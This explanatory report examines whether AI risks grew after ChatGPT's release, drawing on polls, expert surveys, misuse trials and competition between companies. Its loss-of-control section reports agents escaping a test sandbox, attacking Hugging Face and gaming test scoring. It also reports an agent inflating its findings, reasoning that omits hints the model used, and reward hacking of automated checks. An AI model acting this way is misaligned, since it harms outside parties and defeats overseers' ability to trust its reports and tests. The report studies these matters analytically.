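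More than 90% of ChatGPT's current users arrived after its first year, when the models were much better and the novelty had worn off. Growth then slowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI also announced a billion *monthly* users in June 2026. Monthly totals are always at least as large as weekly ones, so comparing a weekly figure with a later monthly one can suggest growth that didn't happen.

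### Which changes in opinion lasted

Press coverage rose faster than public concern. In a 2024 study of popular English-language news sites, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund found that attention to AI had risen tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Articles also linked AI with danger more often. But newspapers can change their subject within days, and surveys are a better guide to what people think.

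The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the best series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The dates and results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) are:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
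| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded its question slightly differently in 2021, referring to "computer programs" and giving examples, so the small change between the first two surveys means little. The 14-point jump in 2023 is far too large to be sampling error, which was under two points either way in the latest survey. Most of the jump came from people who had been evenly divided, whose share fell by ten points.

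Concern had hardly changed by the December 2022 survey, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so a million people trying the chatbot and the first burst of publicity didn't immediately alarm the country. Over the next eight months, people also heard about GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause, and a statement by leading researchers about the risk of extinction. The survey can't separate the effects of these events.

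Opinion kept changing within age groups even though the later national results look flat. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. These changes nearly cancel out in the national figure. Nationally, the higher concern and lower excitement have now lasted three years.

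### Other attention shocks in AI

ChatGPT was not the first AI system to cause an attention shock, a sudden, large rise in public, press and political interest. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described a chatbot called ELIZA. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in the user's sentence and fitting some of the words into a ready-made reply. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask about their family. The program learned nothing and was only a small technical advance. Few people could use a computer then, but some who tried ELIZA reacted strongly. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

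In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ games to 2½. *Newsweek* had put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". But an earlier version had lost to Kasparov by 4–2 15 months before, and the new one relied mainly on the same method, searching through possible moves, at about twice the speed. The win was famous, but it continued a fairly smooth trend. IBM soon retired the machine, and the public had no way to use it.

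AlphaGo was a bigger technical step. Google DeepMind combined deep networks with search to play Go, a board game with far too many positions for Deep Blue's approach. In January 2016 DeepMind reported that the program had won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and had beaten the European champion 5–0, a result researchers had thought was at least ten years away. Most of the reaction came in March, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in Seoul. DeepMind puts the audience at over 200 million. Within days, the South Korean government announced about $860 million for AI research.

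After ChatGPT, another shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, but o1 had been available in some form since the previous September. DeepSeek's main contribution was to let anyone download the model and to publish much of its method, whereas OpenAI had kept its own secret. The reaction was enormous for a moderate technical step. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors were alarmed partly by a training cost of under $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier, and it covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. Nvidia's shares reached new highs by the summer.

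The size of the public reaction is not a reliable measure of the size of the technical advance. A contest with a human champion, a free product or a threat to share prices attracts attention more reliably than a better method does. A list of famous shocks also leaves out important advances that hardly anyone noticed, such as the transformer in 2017. ChatGPT differs from the earlier cases mainly because people could keep using it after the news coverage died down.

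### Whether the alarm follows a familiar cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in many social problems rises and falls in a regular way, which he called the issue-attention cycle. He described five stages:

1. Experts know about the problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
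3. They realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals, while the organisations and rules created to deal with it continue.

Downs thought conditions were often worse in the first stage than when the public became alarmed. So in his theory, a surge of attention doesn't show that a problem has just appeared or grown.

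Americans have not clearly reached the fourth stage with AI. They may be in the third, since Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. But the surveys test this only indirectly, because Downs was writing about attention, and people can stay worried about something they rarely think about. Conversation shows small signs of having levelled off. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the number of posts on the Reddit forum did not grow with the number of subscribers.

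Downs also expected the cycle mainly for problems that harm only a minority of people. AI may not fit this description, because 71% of Americans now expect it to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and new models keep bringing it back into the news.

Grady and Castro, analysts at a technology think tank called the Center for Data Innovation, make a more specific prediction in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. They argue that new inventions cause a "tech panic", in which campaigners exaggerate the dangers, journalists and politicians repeat the exaggerations, and the fear fades once people become familiar with the technology. Their examples include novels, which Victorian newspapers blamed for suicides, and jazz records, which a doctor in 1927 blamed for tooth decay. They placed generative AI in the stage of rising panic and urged governments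 to delay new laws aimed at it.

Fear should then have fallen as more people used chatbots. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though it changed the question slightly in the last survey. Concern was 52% in both years. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet concern has risen most among those under 30. The overall pattern doesn't fit the theory, although the decline in concern among people aged 50 to 64 does.

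Grady and Castro could answer that three years is too short, since the panic over novels lasted most of a century. But a government in 2026 can't use a theory that allows for such long panics to judge whether a particular fear is groundless. Their examples are also selective. People had good reasons to worry about asbestos and leaded petrol, and familiarity made both seem safer than they were. Even the history of recorded sound is less reassuring than they suggest, because talking pictures ended the jobs of most musicians who had accompanied silent films.

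### What attention is good evidence of

Public attention to ChatGPT is good evidence that people gained access to advanced AI tools. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of Americans' web browsing, treats ChatGPT's release as a sharp break in households' ability to use them. It also counts a household as an adopter after a single use, which is a reasonable measure of access but not of lasting value.

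Repeated use and payment are better signs that a product is useful. More than 100 million people, about one in twelve weekly users, now pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. In the February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 30% of American adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected it to be good. High use therefore doesn't show confidence in where the technology is going, since people can find a product useful and still worry about that.

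Surveys and press coverage measure how prominent a subject is in people's minds. That prominence matters in politics, but it reveals little about how a model works or which laboratory is ahead. It is also weak evidence of danger, partly because journalists and campaigners can amplify a risk or play it down. Pew's question about concern doesn't mention any particular harm, so a respondent who fears losing a job and one who fears human extinction give the same answer. Figures on use are more relevant to risk because they measure exposure, whether or not users are worried. For example, one in five American adults now gets medical advice from chatbots.

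## Comparing AI risks before and after ChatGPT

Judging whether AI became more dangerous after 2022 requires comparing earlier and later estimates. A few exist, because AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions shortly before ChatGPT's release and again about a year after it. There are also dated trials and incidents for particular dangers, such as biological weapons and cyber attacks.

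### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* ran from June to August 2022 and covered people who had recently published at two large machine learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with authors from those two conferences and four other venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents a further wave from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the main figures from that wave.

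All three waves included questions about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also covered the likelihood that future AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity.

| | Summer 2022 | Autumn 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
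| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines could do every occupation by | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or similar, median probability | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or similar, mean probability | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

Between the first two waves, the forecast date changed much more than the risk estimate. The forecast for machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The median risk estimate did not change. On a similar question about people losing control of advanced AI, the median was 10% both times and the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%.

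Only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, so the comparison could miss a modest change. The mean answer rose by half a percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +4 points, calculated from the published spread of answers.

The median then doubled by December 2024, but the mean rose only two points. People usually answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give at least 10%, even if few answers have changed. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024 across all wordings combined. Opinion had probably shifted a little towards concern.

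The risk over the next few years can also change while the total risk stays the same. Suppose a researcher is sure high-level machine intelligence will arrive eventually and thinks it will then have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chance of its arrival by 2040 rises from 25% to 45%, the total risk is still 5%, but the risk before 2040 rises from 1.25% to 2.25%. Respondents may have reasoned this way. Their view of what would follow the arrival of such machines hardly changed, and their median estimate of the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that arrival was 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

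These forecasts come from people who know AI well but have no special skill at forecasting. In 2023 they expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. By September 2026, people were already using AI on problems that had been open for decades, according to *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The forecast dates also depend on which curve the analyst fits to each person's answers and how the analyst combines the curves (Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

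After the survey's 2023 wave, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitations didn't mention risk and that the median was also 5% among people who had given the subject little thought. This makes a large bias unlikely, although it doesn't show that the 5% is accurate.

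AI researchers saw some risk of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome before the excitement over ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a median estimate of 5% in a 2016 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found 2% in a 2019 survey that worded the question differently.

Panels of experts disagree so much about the level of risk that changes within one series of surveys are more useful than any single estimate. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

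Another panel gave a far lower figure a few months later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, even though the threshold for deaths was much lower than the first panel's. The 18 risks overlap, and the first panel may have added up losses from many small events, but the gap is still very large.

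### Biological weapons

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) said that future models might help non-experts with biological or chemical weapons, but that the models then in use did not appear to have abilities that dangerous.

Two trials in January 2024 supported this. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, and gave them research tasks on biological threats. Half of each group used only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised average accuracy, which judges scored out of 10, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI's statistical correction for measuring many outcomes was too strict, which made a real effect easy to miss.

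RAND, an American research institute, gave small teams seven weeks to plan an imaginary attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had an LLM. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were.

By 2025 the developers were less confident that their models could not help someone do severe harm. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters for a narrow class of dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. In its planning trial, participants with the model scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic said it had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold, but could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, also without firm evidence that the system could help a novice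 do severe harm.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a group of governments, treats these decisions as a general development of 2025. Several companies added safeguards because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. The decisions are good evidence that companies could no longer argue that their models were safe because they were too weak to matter, but weaker evidence of how much the danger had grown.

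Written plans are also easier than laboratory work. In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of harmless laboratory tasks over several weeks, with or without LLMs. It published the results in 2026. Four people with LLMs and five without them completed the core series. The LLM group did slightly better on individual tasks, with an estimated gain of about 1.4-fold for a typical task in a statistical model (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

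So few people finished that the main result can't rule out a substantial effect. Small gains can also compound. A 1.4-fold improvement at each of five independent steps would make success about five times as likely (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4). The direct count shows no sign of an increase that large, but the models tested were from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. These attempts show that some people want such help, but reveal little about how useful it was. AI has probably made a biological attack more likely since 2022, mainly by making expert advice easier to get. The published trials don't establish a tenfold increase, the threshold suggested earlier for a rare event.

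### Cyber attacks and fraud

The evidence of change is stronger in computer security, where a model can do most of the work itself. In February 2024, OpenAI closed accounts used by five government-linked hacking groups, though it judged that GPT-4 gave them only limited help beyond what non-AI tools offered.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work, although the agent's reports sometimes included things it hadn't found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

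On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of models from OpenAI and Google. News leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass attacks.

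The flaws were in PHP before anyone ran an AI audit, but AI made it easier to look for them. Defenders benefited first this time, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience. But attackers can use the same models, and defenders have to install a fix on every server because an attacker needs only one that is still open. One success in October does not show which side gains overall.

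Money lost to crime gives a partial check. Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. That sounds like an effect of AI until one looks at the years before. The FBI's figure for 2019 was $3.5 billion, which gives these growth rates:

- 2019 to 2022: (10.3/3.5)^(1/3) ≈ 1.43, or 43% a year
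- 2022 to 2025: (21/10.3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.27, or 27% a year

Losses grew more slowly after ChatGPT than before it. AI may still have added to them, since growth might have slowed even more without it, and many victims never report a crime. But the doubling alone is poor evidence of a new risk. The institute's experts expect AI to have a larger effect in future. Their median forecast for losses in 2031 is $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. They often cited deepfakes and personalised messages as reasons.

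### Everyday harms and the trouble with counting them

Most of the recorded harm is less dramatic. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed deepfakes, scams and biased outputs among the harms that general-purpose AI was already causing.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, tried to list such risks more systematically in July 2024. Its profile of generative AI contains 12 risks that the technology either creates or makes worse. NIST doesn't label each one as new or worsened, so readers have to sort some of them themselves.

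False information stated confidently, which NIST calls confabulation, is mostly new in this form, since a program that scores loan applications can't make up a court case. Leaks of personal data, biased decisions and abusive images are older problems that generative AI can make easier to cause or more common. Information security includes both old and new risks, because AI makes familiar attacks easier and is also a new target. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that a model later processes and follows.

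NIST also included help with biological and chemical weapons, although it cited early research that found minimal assistance beyond what a search engine provides. The list therefore identifies scenarios but gives much less information about how likely they are.

Incident databases offer numbers for comparing AI risks before and after ChatGPT, but their counts also depend on reporting. The best known, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and relies heavily on news reports. Stanford's AI Index used it to count 123 incidents for 2023. The next year's edition gave 149 for 2023 and 233 for 2024. The 2023 figure rose because the database had received more reports about that year in the meantime.

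A count of this kind is the product of three things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

Here is an invented case in which all three change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI (millions) | 100 | 300 |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reach the database | 2% | 8% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 120 |

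The incident count rises sixfold, even though total harm rises only by half and each use becomes half as dangerous. Something similar could have happened after 2022, since press attention to AI rose tenfold within six months of ChatGPT's release. A journalist who would have written about a "software error" in 2021 may also now write about an "AI failure". In addition, a database counts a wrongly labelled photograph and a death as one incident each. Incident databases are useful for learning what can go wrong and for checking whether a feared scenario has ever happened. Measuring a trend with them would require a fixed set of sources and a record of how severe each harm was.

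### Loss of control

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed AI that escapes human control through deception as a possible future danger, but thought it unclear whether models would develop that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a lasting loss of control. It added that they were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own, and that models distinguished tests from real use more often than before.

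Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment during a cyber security exercise and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, summarises an investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Most were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

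In the incident, agents coordinated against an outside company without anyone asking them to, which had previously been only a theoretical scenario. This was still far from a permanent loss of control, since the agents were trying to get a better test score and their developer could investigate what they had done.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. (Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) In October, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

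If limited capability is the main protection, that protection weakens as models improve. On 5 November METR published a separate study of how fast they are improving, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic had removed the most important data from the public version, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

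Some specialists now expect the danger soon. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But Mother Jones found that most people who fear such outcomes think they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. This evidence makes a serious loss of control within the next several years look more likely than it did in 2022. The best outside judgement is still that the present risk is low, but the basis for that judgement is unusually weak.

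### Whether LLMs are safer than the AI theorists imagined

Some people became less worried once LLMs were the leading kind of AI. Much of the older theory concerned a machine that would learn by trial and error and might understand very little about people. LLMs learn from human writing, so they usually interpret requests well. A model that only predicts text has no obvious lasting goal. When a model writes out its reasoning, developers can check that reasoning for signs of trouble.

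The usual reply to the first point is that knowing what people want is different from acting on it. The agents in July probably understood the purpose of a test, but they found a way to score well without doing what it was meant to measure.

A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to what the model is doing. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the right answer to questions and examined the cases in which a model used them. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. People can still catch many problems by reading a model's reasoning, but they can't conclude that there were no problems just because they found none there.

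Another reply is that even if a sudden takeover is less likely, humanity could lose control without one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, buy and take part. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, that need disappears. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist, because companies with more economic power can also shape politics and public opinion.

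This could happen without any AI disobeying, so better control of individual models would not prevent it. The argument is hard to test, however, because the early stages might look like ordinary automation. Past automation often left people richer, and voters could insist on protections while they still have the power.

The comparison with older theory also starts too early to settle the dispute over ChatGPT. LLMs were already the leading approach in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. If they are safer than the machines people imagined in 2014, the risk estimate should have fallen before the release. Since then, developers have been making LLMs more like those imagined machines.

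### How later training added capability

From late 2024, developers relied increasingly on a further stage after pre-training, which uses problems whose answers a computer can check:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, including its reasoning.
2. A program checks each result, for example by comparing a number or running a piece of code.
3. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

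DeepSeek's method for R1 compares each attempt with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt then gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, before a further adjustment for how much the scores vary. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from them. The problems therefore need to be hard enough that the model fails sometimes but not always.

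This avoids a weakness of human feedback, since a wrong answer can't earn a high score by sounding pleasant. But it rewards any answer that passes the check, so a model can cheat by exploiting a fault in the checking program and still get full marks. This is a plausible partial explanation for the agents' behaviour in July.

Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results, which the model uses to generate its next step. Small gains in reliability matter even more for agents than they did for early chatbots, because agents' tasks have many more steps. An agent that can't correct its mistakes completes 100 steps in a row only 37% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but 90% of the time if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Greater reliability makes agents more useful to attackers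 as well as to ordinary customers.

In 2025, METR measured the length of software tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and seemed to be growing faster from 2024. The trend started well before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the apparent acceleration fits the arrival of new training methods better than that release.

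### Dividing the responsibility

Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input, such as data or funding. Respondents thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and researcher effort and better algorithms least, but they thought every input had mattered substantially. The answers are rough, because so many people chose exactly 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

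Experts also expect risk to follow capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Neither description includes public attention. These are opinions about the future, but they show that specialists can believe AI's risks depend heavily on progress without treating publicity as the cause.

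The transformer made today's models practical, so it contributed to all the changes described here. But it can't by itself explain a difference between 2022 and 2026, because developers had it throughout. Larger training runs explain some of the difference, particularly models' broad knowledge of subjects such as biology. Later training and the use of models as agents are more direct causes of the changes in cyber attack and loss-of-control risks, since both dangers require a system that can carry out many steps.

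| Risk | Likely change, October 2022 to late 2026 | Most direct cause |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Higher, by an uncertain amount | Scale and later training |
| Cyber attacks with AI | AI does much more of the work, but the effect on total losses is unclear | Later training and agents |
| Agents acting against their developers' wishes | From a theoretical concern to a serious incident | Later training and agents |
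| False answers that reach the public | Many more people exposed | ChatGPT's release and its rivals |

ChatGPT's release directly affected mainly the last of these, by increasing the number of users. Its indirect effect, through the investment it attracted, may be larger. The contributions of these causes can't be separated exactly because they depend on one another. The later training works only on a model that can already solve some of the problems, and building such a model took scale. That scale was affordable partly because the transformer used chips efficiently.

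## How public attention can itself change the risk

Public attention is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, but it can still make AI more or less dangerous. A queue outside a bank is weak evidence that the bank is in trouble, yet a long enough queue can ruin it. Similarly, the public reaction to ChatGPT could have changed the risk even if it proved little about the technology. It might have made companies hurry, brought many more people into contact with faulty systems, or pushed governments to act. It may also matter which dangers people worry about, because governments are more likely to guard against those.

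### Whether competition made companies less careful

Large companies had reasons to keep their chatbots private before ChatGPT. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) traces their caution to embarrassments such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users easily prompted to repeat racist statements in 2016. Google also had a commercial reason, because advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on adverts.

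ChatGPT's popularity made it look commercially risky to delay releasing AI products. Grant and Metz, who reported Google's "code red" for The New York Times, found that the company had reassigned staff from several departments to help develop and release AI products. The departments included Trust and Safety, which works on preventing harm. Google also created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and stated in an internal presentation that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

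Microsoft announced its new Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. The same week, Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, and Google lost over $100 billion in market value, according to Bove's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (2023).

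In March, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop Bard's release because they thought it made dangerous statements. Google released it anyway. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) describes one tester's complaint that Bard's advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. At Microsoft, executive Sam Schillace told colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* (Picciano) reproduces the New York Times report on the Google and Microsoft episodes, which drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees.

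The best-known argument that public attention can itself change the risk appears in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report examines costly signals, which are promises or actions that hurt the sender if it fails to follow through. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's dangers, which could have shown that it took safety seriously. CSET argued that ChatGPT's release overshadowed this account by creating a sense of urgency at other companies, which then tried to speed up or avoid their own safety reviews. It contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude.

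Helen Toner, one of the report's co-authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time. Axios (2023) notes that the report was one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board removed Altman that November and then reinstated him. Most of the report's evidence about Google had already appeared in the press, so the report added more an interpretation than independent confirmation.

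Shorter reviews could let many more serious faults reach the public. Suppose, as an invented example, that testers find and fix a fifth of the remaining serious faults each month. About 26% of the original faults (0.8⁶) would remain after six months and about 51% (0.8³) after three, so halving the testing time would roughly double the number that reach the public.

### What would have happened without ChatGPT

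The race had started before the public noticed it. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress in AI (Confino, 2024). By late 2021 Microsoft was testing a chatbot code-named Sydney with users in India. According to Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, OpenAI shared the model behind the new Bing in the summer of 2022. Microsoft employees had warned about a planned chatbot in the spring of that year, so both the plan and the decision to continue despite objections predated ChatGPT.

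Anthropic had a capable model too. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that the company had feared starting an arms race, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged, according to Willison in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*.

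Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (quoted in Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). Pichai has an interest in making Google seem close behind, but the estimate is plausible. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, and GPT-4's release in 2023 might have set off much the same reaction. ChatGPT therefore probably brought the rush forward by between a few months and a year.

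The belief behind the hurry also turned out to be doubtful. Schillace had written that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term. Microsoft released its chatbot about six weeks before Google's, but before the end of 2023 Nadella was calling his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). In December 2025 Altman declared his own code red because of Google's progress.

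Competition hasn't always led to earlier releases. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article on companies that restrict access to their most capable models because of dangers in computer security and biology. Early release can help companies find faults, although users encounter them first. Microsoft said it learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the lab, including that very long conversations could confuse the chatbot. It then limited the length of conversations.

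### More users, more failures

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations (an invented rate). The last column assumes that failures happen independently, so the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−expected failures).

| Conversations a week | Expected failures a week | Chance of at least one that week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
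| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

If the developer made the chatbot ten times safer while use grew from a million conversations a week to a billion, failures would rise from one a week to 100. More people would be harmed, even though each user would be safer.

A failure that occurs once in a million conversations is hard to find before release. A company that tested 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million, the company would need about three million conversations without a failure, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be about 5% (*e*^(−3) ≈ 0.05).

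Mass use of ChatGPT overwhelmed the main safeguard at Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer programming questions. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, the site's moderators temporarily banned answers written with the chatbot. People had posted thousands of them. Many were wrong but looked right, so someone with expert knowledge had to read each one carefully, and the volunteers couldn't keep up. A few false answers a day would have been only a nuisance. GPT-3 had been available for longer without causing a problem on this scale.

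Rare, more serious cases also add up. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause their distress, and some may have received useful help. But if one in a thousand of them got a response that made things worse, that would be 1,200 people a week.

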